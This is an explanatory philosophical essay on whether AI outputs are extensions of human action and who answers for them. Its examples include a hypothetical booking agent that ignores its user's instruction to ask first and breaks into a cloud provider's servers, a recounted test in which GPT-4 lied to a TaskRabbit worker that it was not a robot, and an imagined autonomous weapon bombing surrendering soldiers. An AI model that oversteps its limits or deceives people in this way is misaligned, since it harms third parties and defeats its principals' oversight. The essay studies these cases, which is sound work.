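# AI decisions as extensions of human action, and what happens to that view when systems pursue goals no one set

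## What it means to call an AI decision an extension of human action

People who build, sell and regulate artificial intelligence often treat what an AI system does as something people do through it. They treat a trading program's order as the trading firm's order, for example, and a chatbot's reply as the reply of the company that runs it. In this report, the extension view is the claim that an AI system's outputs are part of the actions of the people who design, deploy or use it. The view is appealing in practice because it always makes someone accountable for the result, and it fits well enough while systems do what people ask. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out over several steps with tools such as a web browser, because nobody chooses most of those steps in advance.

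*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presents a hypothetical test case. A working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community, convened by IMDA, developed it. In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from a firm, Company Y. She gives it access to an online document containing her name, phone number and card details, and with every new task she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight the cloud provider that hosts the document is down for maintenance, and the agent breaks into the provider's servers to get the data. The break-in causes more downtime and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity theft.

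No one told the agent to hack anything, and one of Alice's instructions told it to stop and ask. Its chain of thought, the running text that such a model produces before it acts, classed the break-in as a high-impact action that called for Alice's permission. The text then gave grounds for going ahead anyway: Alice was asleep and the class might soon fill up. (The group warned that this kind of text may not faithfully record what led to the action.)

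The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by an executive at GovTech Singapore, retells the story without mentioning that it is invented, and falsely adds that "real people lost real money". But the column also states the extension view's conclusion concisely, saying that whatever an agent does "traces back to a human or a company somewhere in the chain".

### The argument

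Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. What an AI system puts out depends on purposes and choices that people supplied when they trained it, set it up and gave it a task.
2. The system has no purposes of its own, in the sense that would make an act its own.
3. So its outputs belong to the action of those people.
4. So those people answer for its outputs.

Whether an AI system's output expresses someone's purposes is a separate question from whether someone is responsible for it. If a dog bites the postman, the owner may well have to pay, even though the bite expresses no purpose of the owner's. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint does it on purpose, but hardly anyone would blame her. Courts and customers can usually find a person to hold responsible for what an AI system did, but this does little to support the extension view, because they might be right to do so even if the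 output was no part of that person's action.

Whether the system has purposes of its own depends on what the phrase means. In a modest sense, agency is the capacity to pursue goals in a way that responds to the surroundings. The booking assistant has this capacity, since it took another route to the data when the first one closed. Philosophers usually mean something stronger. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, to exercise agency is to act intentionally, which typically means acting for a reason. The most common theory adds that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the act in the right way. Philosophers disagree about what a language model would need in order to have beliefs and intentions. Daniel Dennett thought it appropriate to ascribe them wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and the assistant plausibly passes that test.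 Most defenders of the standard theory also require the right internal states with the right contents.

A still stronger sense of agency includes the ability to answer for one's acts. IMDA's group considered it clear that AI agents lack this ability, since they are not persons, in law or otherwise, and nobody can meaningfully hold them to account. A defender of the extension view therefore needs to claim only that the assistant has the wrong kind of agency, and would be unwise to claim that it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports roughly this argument from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who denies that computers have any purpose that comes from the freedom to act.

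An old example gives some support to the step from the premises to "their outputs belong to our action." You turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that this is one event under two descriptions, intentional as turning on the light and unintentional as alerting the burglar. On their view, alerting the burglar is something you did because the event is intentional under one of those descriptions. Alvin Goldman instead counted two actions, with the flick of the switch generating the warning, but he also attributed both to you. So an effect can be part of what you did even if you didn't want it or know about it.

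This is probably the best resource the extension view has for a case like Alice's, but it may not be enough. Once you flick a switch, no one has to select anything else for the room to light up. Between Alice's instruction and the break-in, the agent selected among courses of action and took one that her instructions ruled out, so it seems strained to call the instruction and the break-in a single event under two descriptions. Goldman's looser notion of one action generating another might cover the case, but it might also turn everything a courier does on the way into the customer's own action.

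### Purposes, control and responsibility

Two conditions help assess how well the extension view fits a given case. The purpose condition requires that an output serve a goal someone set or would endorse. The control condition requires that someone be able to supervise, stop or change the system. These closely resemble two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed. In their version, a system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and its outcomes should be traceable to a decision by someone with enough knowledge and moral awareness to answer for them.

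The break-in only partly meets the purpose condition. It served a goal Alice had set, getting a place in the class, but it violated a limit she had also set, and it is hard to believe she would have endorsed it. IMDA's group points out that when an agent follows its instructions, its conduct gives effect to the intention of whoever gave them, and existing legal doctrines can "look through" the agent to that person. When the agent deviates, there may be no human intention behind the specific act. Alice chose the goal in the booking story but not the break-in, so a lawyer who looks through the agent finds her wish for a class and her instruction to ask first.

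Control over an AI system varies by role and over time, and three roles matter most. A developer builds and trains the system, a deployer puts it to work, and a user gives it a task. IMDA's group used a more detailed list that also includes firms that supply tools and platforms. In the story, the developer is the firm behind the underlying model. Company Y is the deployer, though it also assembled the agent, and one firm can hold two roles. Alice is the user. The group briefly considered treating her as a deployer too, because she had set goals and constraints for the agent, but generally opposed the idea.

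The developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, but could not see Alice's booking. Company Y could test the agent for unsafe behaviour and require a person's approval at certain points. Alice could write careful prompts and watch the agent work, but she was asleep at midnight. The case meets the control condition if it requires only that somebody could have changed the system beforehand. If somebody must also have been able to step in at the moment of the break-in, the case probably fails, because nothing in the story suggests that anyone at Company Y was watching. This stricter reading would require constant supervision of any agent that may do something unexpected at any point, and several of the group's remarks concern how heavy that burden would be for an ordinary user.

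"Responsible" covers three different things here. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of it require that the person contributed causally and had some control, could have known what might follow, and chose freely. Alice chose freely and her instruction helped to cause the break-in, but someone who asks for a booking and adds "check with me first" could hardly have expected a cyberattack. Some members of IMDA's group suggested that, because everybody now knows agents behave unpredictably, everyone who develops, deploys or uses one might count as having foreseen and accepted the risk. That seems an insufficient reason to blame Alice, since she could have known that something might go wrong without knowing what.

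Accountability means owing an explanation and a remedy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished it from liability. Once someone is found to blame and make pay, no one else is liable, but everyone connected with the outcome remains accountable. Company Y would owe people an explanation of why the instruction to ask first failed, whether or not the company had been careless.

Liability means owing compensation or a penalty under the law. Company Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does, but the strangers whose data leaked never agreed to those terms. The group also took seriously the possibility that the break-in happened even though every party had taken reasonable care. It did not settle who should bear the loss in that case.

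### From extended bodies to extended minds

The idea that technology extends people is much older than AI. The German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that people unconsciously project the form of their organs into their tools, so that the bent finger becomes a hook and the hollow of the hand a bowl. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, focused on function rather than form, arguing that clothing extends the skin, the wheel extends the feet, and electric media extend the nervous system. He expected a last stage in which technology would simulate consciousness. Scholars disagree about how closely the two theories are related. *Operations of Culture*, an essay on Kapp, finds his influence in McLuhan, while Maye and Scholz think it a mistake to class Kapp as a forerunner of McLuhan's idea of technology as prosthesis. Brey (2000) points out in *Theories of Technology as Extension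 of Human Faculties* that neither theory holds for all technology: a fishing net looks like no organ, and no human faculty gives off light as a lamp does. Brey proposes instead that artifacts extend the means by which people realise their intentions, but not the intentions themselves. On this view, Alice's agent gave her new means of getting into a class, including one she had not asked for.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, moved the idea from the body to thinking. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing the button and rotating it on the screen takes about 300, and players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should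 also count when part of it happens outside. They then extend the argument to beliefs, a step that Gertler, a philosopher of mind, calls more contentious. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Their argument depends on Otto constantly relying on the notebook, having easy access to its contents and automatically endorsing what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time, though this fourth feature may not be necessary.

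The extension view of AI differs from Clark and Chalmers's thesis about Otto's notebook because it concerns extending someone's action, not their thinking. Otto reads the notebook and then acts himself. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would walk to the wrong place, and the walking would still be his. Clark and Chalmers make this distinction when they write that shuffling the letter tiles in a game of Scrabble "is not part of action; it is part of thought". When Alice gives an agent an instruction, the effects reach other people before anything comes back to her that she could endorse or reject. The document with her card details is the thing in her story that most resembles Otto's notebook. Reading it would have been something like remembering, but breaking into a server to reach it is an act that affects strangers.

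Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, make a related distinction between AI devices that work as non-autonomous parts of a person's own thinking and autonomous systems. A navigation app is the first kind for a taxi driver who has used it for so long that she could barely find her way without it. A delivery robot is the second kind. They treat whether the app is part of the driver's thinking as a separate question from whether it is part of her as the agent who acts. Such devices affect responsibility by changing what the person can do. For example, they ask whether a young athlete with ADHD deserves more or less credit for not lashing out at his teammates when his smartwatch warns him of an oncoming anxiety attack. That question concerns the athlete's own conduct, while the case of Alice's agent concerns an event in which she took no part after giving the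 instruction.

### Four versions of the view

Writers who call AI an extension of human action mean at least four different things by it.

- On the tool version, an AI system is an instrument like a hammer, and what it does is simply what the person using it did.
- On the component version, which is close to Johnson's, the system shapes what happens and belongs in any moral assessment of it, but only as one part of an action whose agents are the designers and users.
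- On the extended-agency version, which the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson and the philosopher Jörg Noller defend in different forms, person and system together make up one larger agent, and the act belongs to that agent.
- On the supervised-collaborator version, which the philosopher Sven Nyholm developed, the system has some agency of its own but exercises it under the direction of people, who carry the responsibility.

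The booking story raises a different problem for each version. The tool version fits it worst, because a tool does not come up with a second plan when the first one fails. The component version can accommodate a second plan only if the designers' and users' purposes still account for it, so it depends on the purpose condition. Extended agency requires a system that works as part of the person, and Telakivi and colleagues reserve that description for devices that are not autonomous, which excludes an agent working alone at midnight. The collaborator version has the least trouble with what the agent did, because it already allows the system some agency. But it depends almost entirely on the control condition, and so on how much supervision someone who has gone to bed can still exercise.

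## How human purposes are said to enter a machine's output

A boss who dictates a letter to a clerk puts his purpose into it by choosing the words. If a language model writes the letter from a one-line request instead, nobody chooses most of the words. If the letter still counts as part of what the boss did, his purpose, or somebody else's, must have entered it in some other way.

Defenders of the extension view have proposed at least five sources of human purpose in a machine's output: the people who designed and use the system, its role as somebody's representative, the goals set by its design, the human writing it learned from, and the act of switching it on. A defender can accept several of these at once.

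### Designers, users and the thing between them

Johnson, the main source of the component version, denies that computers have intentions of their own, but she distinguishes them from natural objects. Once running, a computer system behaves from necessity, as a falling rock does, but people made it and put it to work on purpose, and their purposes shape what it does. She therefore says the system has intentionality, meaning roughly that its behaviour is directed at something because somebody directed it there. When a person acts with such an artifact, the designer, the artifact and the user are all part of the action.

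Johnson pressed this point against Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had described agency so abstractly that computers qualify. As Popa recounts in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an agent in their sense only has to interact with its surroundings, operate without outside influence and learn from earlier interactions. The definition includes neither goals nor designers. Johnson replied that people design these systems, which operate in a social setting, so a description that leaves those people out is inadequate for moral assessment. In later work, she and Mario Verdicchio explicitly separated the AI system's causal role from the intentions of its designers and users, and held that responsibility always falls on humans.

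Johnson's account works well for a speed bump. The engineer who designed it and the council that installed it both wanted drivers to slow down, and drivers do. The account works less well for a system that learns, because its designers choose a training procedure and a lot of data, and only then find out how the system behaves. If it behaves as they hoped, the account fits. If it doesn't, as with Alice's booking agent, the designer, the artifact and the user have all contributed to an outcome that no one intended. Johnson's account is useful for identifying whom to question about the break-in, but it doesn't supply a human intention that the break-in carried out.

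Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, tries to close this gap by tracing more of the behaviour to human decisions. He holds that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and otherwise behave deterministically. On his account, ChatGPT's results vary because its developers deliberately built in random parameters, so the variation also results from a choice. When a system fails to do its job, manufacturers and operators adjust it, as people do with tools. He concludes that, until someone builds artificial general intelligence, what AI systems produce is "primarily the result of design decisions, including random factors or errors".

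This argument goes wrong in its use of the word "errors". A company that knowingly releases software with bugs has accepted that there will be bugs, but it hasn't chosen the particular bug that wipes a user's hard drive. The condition about general intelligence is also harder to meet than it seems. Rehak reserves that term for machines with motivation, consciousness and emotions, and classes every existing system, including large language models, as built for a specific task area. A system could therefore become far better at finding its own means to an end, including means its designers would hate, without ever meeting the condition.

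### Acting for a client

Lawyers, stockbrokers and managers of performers pursue their clients' interests within the limits of a role, and their personal interest lies in doing the job. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, call this surrogate agency and argue that it is a good model for computer agents. A user who wants some outcome gives a program information and expects it to pursue that outcome within certain constraints. On this model, the user's purposes enter the program's output the way a client's purposes enter a broker's trades. When a broker buys shares for a client at 10:42, the client has bought them in the ordinary sense, even though the client never chose that time.

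The broker is a much better comparison than the speed bump, since a broker also selects the means. Johnson and Powers note differences too. A human representative must often gather information and keep it up to date, while a computer agent relies on its program and its user for this. They ask whether a program can "know" when it is appropriate to give up a client's information, perhaps to a government or a marketing agency. They also note that a client can sue a human representative who falls below a certain standard of diligence or authority, and they suggest developing such standards for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts them into operation.

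The idea of authority creates a problem for the purpose condition. Suppose a broker can't get hold of his client's account details and breaks into her bank to find them. We would say that he exceeded his authority, and treat the burglary as his act rather than something the client did through him. The comparison therefore explains well both how an agent's ordinary work can express a client's purposes and why a break-in doesn't. But the broker is at least another person to whom we can attribute the burglary. If Johnson is right that a computer has no intentions of its own, there is no such person when a computer does something similar.

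### Goals and sub-goals

Popa thinks a defender of human purposes can grant machines more than Johnson does. She accepts that AI systems have agency in roughly the modest sense, which requires a goal but no beliefs or desires, and asks whose goal it is. Adult humans can act on their own goals, and animals have the goals of survival and reproduction even if they can't represent them. She argues that an AI system's goals, by contrast, come from the problems people want it to solve.

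Her main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and suggests seeking help. Nobody gives it every scenario in advance, and it learns to recognise warning signs from what the patient enters. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. You could study how the software works without seeing why this makes sense. The reason is that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

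Popa allows that an AI system might set goals for itself, but she treats these as sub-goals, adopted to deal with particular challenges in reaching the goal its designers set. She applies this even to artificial organisms. If they had offspring, the explanation would lie in the research project. Perhaps the scientists found reproduction cheaper than making each generation from scratch. She says that talk of design is literal for AI, whereas in biology natural selection can produce traits that only look designed for a purpose.

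Put as steps, the argument is this:

1. An AI system can pursue goals, and may set some of them itself.
2. Its highest-level goal comes from a design that people made for their own ends.
3. Any goal it sets itself is a means to that highest-level goal.
4. So the goals behind its behaviour are human goals, even when no one is directing it.

The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Even a system designed by people might acquire a goal that serves its designers' ends most of the time and conflicts with them the rest of the time. Popa cites a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey, who found that most approaches did not show machines identifying goals for themselves, but that finding was about the technology available then. Whether training can produce a goal that differs from the intended one is an empirical question.

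Popa does discuss machines that go wrong. A robot toy meant to entertain a child learns to run around the apartment and injures the child in a collision. In her view, the robot may have acted in line with its intended goal, but it broke another norm, safety, which its makers should have taken into account. A Mars rover learns better ways to explore but then falls into a hole. She holds that this undermines the goal of exploring and that the engineers should design for it next time.

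Both verdicts seem right, but the human goal in these cases is the standard by which the behaviour counts as a failure. Whatever the rover does will either serve the goal of exploring or fall short of it, so nothing it does could show that the goal behind its behaviour was something else. The view is very hard to refute because it slightly changes the subject, from whether a particular output served anyone's goal, which is what the purpose condition concerns, to what the machine is for.

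### Purposes in the training data

Human purposes may also enter a system through what it learns from. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, argues that both the data and the algorithms of neural networks carry them. People wrote the text on the internet for reasons, and it carries their meanings and intentions. Anyone who publishes online may be contributing to a future system. ChatGPT learned from several hundred billion tokens (pieces of text), all of which ultimately came from humans. Under the definition Noller uses, an algorithm accomplishes a given purpose, so somebody has to give it one.

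Noller calls intelligence autonomous when it gives itself its purposes and heteronomous when it gets them from something else. He concludes that AI is "always heteronomously interested and motivated" because it needs autonomous human beings to set it going toward an end. But he doesn't infer that it is just a tool. He considers the relations between people and technology that the philosopher Don Ihde distinguished. For example, glasses change how their wearer perceives, and a thermometer gives a reading that someone has to interpret. Noller argues that none of these relations quite fits AI, partly because people are involved in its processing when their own writing feeds the database, so he proposes a new category, the extension relation.

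Training data reflects the many different purposes of the people who wrote it. One person wrote a recipe to help strangers cook, another wrote a scam email to rob them, and a novelist wrote a speech for a murderer. If a model draws on the scam email and talks a pensioner out of her savings, a human purpose has in some sense reached the output. But it may not be a purpose of anyone who built, deployed or used the model, and those are the people whose action the output is supposed to extend.

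Noller acknowledges that databases may contain stereotypes and that people can distort them deliberately. He therefore requires that the data be as objective and neutral as possible, and that the algorithms used in training "adequately represent human purposes". But developers may fail to meet these requirements, which would be unnecessary if human purposes reached the output whenever the data and algorithms had human origins.

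In a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, Josifović and Noller place more emphasis on what people have to build. They still see AI as an extension of human purposiveness and deny that it is an autonomous moral subject. They propose a "normative interface", an architecture that connects the machine's behaviour with human norms so that the behaviour fits people's purposes, people can make sense of it by their own standards, and someone remains accountable. They don't expect a system to align with people by inferring values from data. Law is their model case, because it has established practices for justifying what people do. Their position is easier to defend than the claim that AI always gets its motivation from people, because they treat the fit between purpose and output as something for engineers and institutions to achieve. They also seem to accept that the fit can be missing.

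### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, relies on the simpler fact that somebody has to turn the machine on. He starts from an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center tested whether OpenAI's model GPT-4 could replicate itself and resist shutdown. It could do neither. During the test it faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The testers hinted, without directly commanding it, that a human worker could solve the puzzle, and GPT-4 contacted one through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason again, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment. No one had told it to lie, which raises the question of whose act the lie was.

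Calderonio answers with a thought experiment about a car factory that runs without people, except that someone must press a button to start each production cycle. The factory normally builds the cars in its blueprint. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that works but differs significantly from the design. Calderonio grants that it may be too much to attribute the altered car entirely to the person who pressed the button, especially if the car turns out to be dangerous. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they were running a program that provided for adapting, and a person had to start it. Even if the factory could build any object, he argues, someone would still have to press the button and say what to build.

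People respond to triggers too, but Calderonio argues that a person can stay in bed when the alarm goes off, and that an organism will act even with no outside trigger, whereas a program won't. If a programmer added a rule that let the system disregard instructions at random, he says, its refusals would carry out the programmer's will, not its own. He also hesitates to say that people delegate tasks to AI systems in the usual sense, because delegation normally involves some acceptance by the other party, and a program cannot decline.

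This shows only that a person's decision was necessary for the outcome, not that the outcome expresses that person's purpose. Suppose the robots had got the missing part by dismantling a car in the staff car park. The theft required the person at the button, but it also required the electrician who wired the button. The person at the button differs from the electrician in having asked for a car, but she didn't ask the robots to steal parts for it.

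The point applies more strongly to longer processes. One instruction can start an agent that works for days, and one program can trigger another. A person started the process, but their request may do little to explain the four-hundredth step.

Calderonio also makes an argument that doesn't depend on purpose. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon had a choice and could foresee that the weapon might make errors, so we can blame him if it kills the wrong person. At one point Calderonio claims only to narrow the responsibility gap (a machine causes harm, and it seems unfair to hold any person responsible) "even if not entirely close it", but by the end he says that whoever presses the button assumes full responsibility. This may well be right about commanders. But the argument supports responsibility for taking a risk, and people can be responsible for the results of a risk without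 having aimed at them.

### Does the machine share the responsibility?

Hanson (2009), *Beyond the skin bag*, also speaks of extended agency but hardly mentions purposes. In one example, a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue. Hanson says that the student, the database, the hardware and the software did this together, though most people would say that the student did it. He reasons that the action required all of them, so together they are its agent. In the same way, he says, a person with a gun is a different agent from the same person without one.

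He then adds that moral responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out. One of his examples is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for organs by factors such as compatibility, age, waiting time and distance from the donor. On his theory, the whole combination of people and machines is responsible for the ranking. But he thinks it unwise to call the computers responsible in their own right, because of doubts about whether machines have the necessary mental qualities.

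The standard objection is that nobody punishes a computer. Hanson answers that courts decide guilt before sentencing, so punishment can't be what makes someone responsible. He also suggests that some punishments are directed at a combination. A court that suspends a reckless driver's licence separates driver and car, and a parent who takes away a toy separates child and toy. The first answer is good. The second is ingenious but hard to believe, since only the driver loses anything when he can't drive.

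The deeper problem is the step from causing an outcome to being responsible for it. Hanson, in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere, in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it. Assigning responsibility to the whole, as Hanson did in 2009, avoids blaming the database on its own, but it doesn't explain why the database belongs in the responsible party. The start-button argument has a similar weakness on the human side, since a person can be causally necessary for an outcome without trying to bring it about.

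Noller explicitly separates his view from Hanson's. Like Hanson, he wants ethics to look at the relation between people and technology, but he traces its purposes to autonomous people, who are "ultimately responsible" for them. He thinks technology extends people's reach while they remain the source of the action, whereas Hanson thinks the agent itself gets bigger. The difference matters to anyone harmed by a system. Under Noller's account, they can turn to people who can explain themselves and compensate them. Hanson says that many extended agencies form for a single task and dissolve when it is finished, so the agent responsible would no longer exist when the victim complained.

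Rehak thinks even loose talk of machines as agents does damage, because it "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations" that program, buy and deploy AI for their own purposes. When people say that AI takes jobs away, for instance, they lose sight of the managers who decided that cutting those jobs would be profitable. This is a sensible warning, and a company in trouble has an obvious motive to blame "the AI". But describing AI as an agent can be convenient for companies and still be accurate, so the warning doesn't show that AI systems lack agency.

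Rehak could keep his conclusion about organisations even if some AI systems pursue goals of their own. He compares the questions that arise when organisations deploy AI with those that arose when they began to use cement, differential equations and sniffer dogs. Cement has no goals, but a sniffer dog presumably does, and its goals probably concern treats more than customs enforcement. We still expect the customs service to answer for how it uses its dogs.

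### Where a goal comes from and what it aims at

Most of these arguments trace something back to people, whether a design, an instruction, a body of text or the press of a button. The general objection is that a goal can come from people without being their goal. Children are the clearest example. Parents have a daughter, teach her to speak, choose her school and praise some of her ambitions more than others. If she grows up to be a burglar, her burglaries aren't her parents' actions, although she learned much of what she needs for them at home. Even if her parents deliberately steer her toward medicine, the wish to be a doctor eventually becomes hers.

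A goal's origin, meaning how it came about and who contributed to it, is distinct from its content, meaning what it aims to bring about. A goal can originate entirely with humans and still aim at something no human ever wanted. Two parties can also share a goal without one acting for the other, as when a stranger wants your candidate to win.

The purpose condition requires a goal that someone set or would endorse. Setting a goal means choosing its content, as Alice did when she asked for a place in the class. If developers train a system and it ends up with a goal they would never have chosen, they have caused that goal without setting it.

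The objection doesn't require an AI system to be like the grown-up daughter, who can reconsider her goals and answer for them. Perhaps no machine can do that, in which case no machine owns a goal in her sense. The goal still might not belong to a person, because it might belong to nobody.

Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that holding programmers responsible for an autonomous machine would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. Calderonio replies that AI systems never fully leave the care of their users. Children gradually depend less on others and make their own decisions, while an AI system, however capable, still needs someone to activate it and give it input.

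If he is right about that dependence, it matters a great deal for the control condition but less for the purpose condition. A two-year-old depends on her parents for nearly everything, but she can still want to put a fork in a socket when they don't want her to. Her dependence gives them a duty to stop her, but it doesn't make her aim theirs.

A better reply can start from Popa's contrast between AI systems and living things. A child has interests that don't depend on what her parents had in mind. Things can go well or badly for her, and her goals make sense in light of her own nature and upbringing. The monitoring software has no such interests, and without its designers' aims it could not get anything right or wrong. So when it misses a patient's relapse, the defender can say that the only real goal is still the human one, and that the software has pursued it badly. This is probably the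 best defence of the purpose condition, and it fits how people talk about most faulty software.

A failure to carry out someone's purpose isn't an expression of that purpose. We can recognise a misprint only by comparing it with what the author meant to write, and we don't conclude that she wrote the misprint. It is also harder to explain a failure as a malfunction when the failure is organised. A program that crashes is simply broken. But if a program keeps finding new ways round obstacles toward a result that nobody wanted, we will predict it better by assuming that the result is its goal than by reading its design documents. A defender of the view can still call this a malfunction and hold the program's builders responsible, but she has then given up the claim that the program was carrying out their purpose.

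## The responsibility gap and the reply from supervision

Holding the builders responsible may not always be fair either. For more than twenty years, some philosophers have argued that when a machine that learns does serious harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. If they are right about these responsibility gaps, people are not always responsible for what AI systems do, so the extension view's conclusion is false no matter how human purposes get into the machine.

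### Harm that nobody could predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and an operator who runs it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. You are responsible if you use a candle properly and burn down your house, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because nothing in the ordinary understanding of candles would lead you to expect an explosion. Matthias thinks responsibility depends on control. The operating manual transfers control to the operator by describing what to expect, and she has control only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them.

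Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Popa discusses a Mars rover and a robot toy, both of which Matthias had described earlier. Matthias's rover photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and steers by those records. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say he never commanded it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover was steering by what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift system in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss a meeting and costs a lot of money.

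More careful engineering wouldn't remove these errors. If a conference takes over the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to keep idle lifts there and then unlearn it, but it learns by trial and error, so some trials must fail. Matthias adds that programmers can't read what a neural network has learned, as they could with a list of rules, and have to infer it by testing. A human supervisor can't always make up for this, because the supervisor may have less information than the machine or be too slow. Anyone trying to run sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building by hand would be too slow. Matthias also thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will have to live with the gap or find a new way to deal with it.

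He accepts that blameless accidents already happen. If a technician on Earth steers an ordinary rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, we don't blame her. We call it an accident and share the cost. He worries that no one will be to blame for a growing class of harms.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "nobody could have predicted this" to "nobody is responsible for it". Nyholm (2017) offers a simple counterexample in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. Suppose you own equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. You know that it is dangerous and that you can't predict or control what it will do. If you use it anyway and it hurts someone, you are responsible. You can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because you knew it was unpredictable when you switched it on.

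Matthias comes close to granting this in a footnote, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without properly advertising its dangers. He calls that a different point, but it may be the main one. In another of his examples, a program looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says that we can't justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if people knew the program's limits beforehand. That seems right, but the reason is that the programmer chose which way the program would err and can defend the choice, not that he lost control. A programmer who made the opposite choice, to avoid frightening healthy patients, would deserve serious blame, even though he would be no better at predicting individual diagnoses.

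So unpredictability changes what we should blame people for, which is usually how they handled a risk. How much they are to blame depends on how likely and how bad the harm was, what they knew, and what they stood to gain. A doctor who prescribes a suitable drug isn't to blame for a rare reaction to it. The randomising device is an easy case because its user knows it is dangerous, whereas Alice had little reason to think her booking assistant was. Even the device's user, like Calderonio's commander, is responsible because she took a risk, not because the harm served a purpose of hers.

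### A weapon that chooses its target

The randomising device doesn't count against Sparrow's argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), because he agrees that being unpredictable isn't the same as being autonomous. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. It made no targeting error and wasn't confused about its orders. If a pilot had done this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime.

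Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The second candidate is the commanding officer. We hold officers responsible when they order artillery fire and a shell lands in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't pick its target. If an autonomous weapon really does pick its own, Sparrow argues, the officer's orders influenced the killing without determining it, and blaming him would be unfair.

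The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering that could move us to pity. If we punished a machine that turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

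The argument matters to Sparrow because he thinks a just war requires that someone be able to answer for each death. He thinks this is the least we owe our enemies, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. He allows that accidents will sometimes make this impossible, but he argues that it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

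Sparrow says that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and infers that no one else can be responsible for them. But two people can both be fully responsible for one killing. If you hire a contract killer, he acts freely and for ends of his own, such as money, and you are still a murderer. Sparrow's officer is different because he didn't want the prisoners dead. A closer comparison is an officer who puts a soldier he knows to be vicious in charge of prisoners. If the soldier freely murders them, we blame the officer as well, for giving him the job. Likewise, a machine's autonomy wouldn't excuse the officer who deployed it if he had good reason to expect such killings.

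Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but can't fully understand their moral significance. He says that when armies of children kill civilians, no one is in control and no one is responsible for the deaths. That is hard to accept, since most of us would blame the adults who armed them. Sparrow could answer that the adults are guilty of arming children but not of each particular killing. If so, the dispute is over whether it is enough for someone to answer for sending the weapon out, or whether someone must also answer for each death as his own act. Relatives of the dead might well want the second, but it isn't obvious that justice always requires it.

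In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately and shows that none had full control of the outcome. The chain of command is a sensible place to look for an answer, because generals don't fully control their human troops either, and we still hold them responsible for some of what those troops do.

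### Wanting someone to punish

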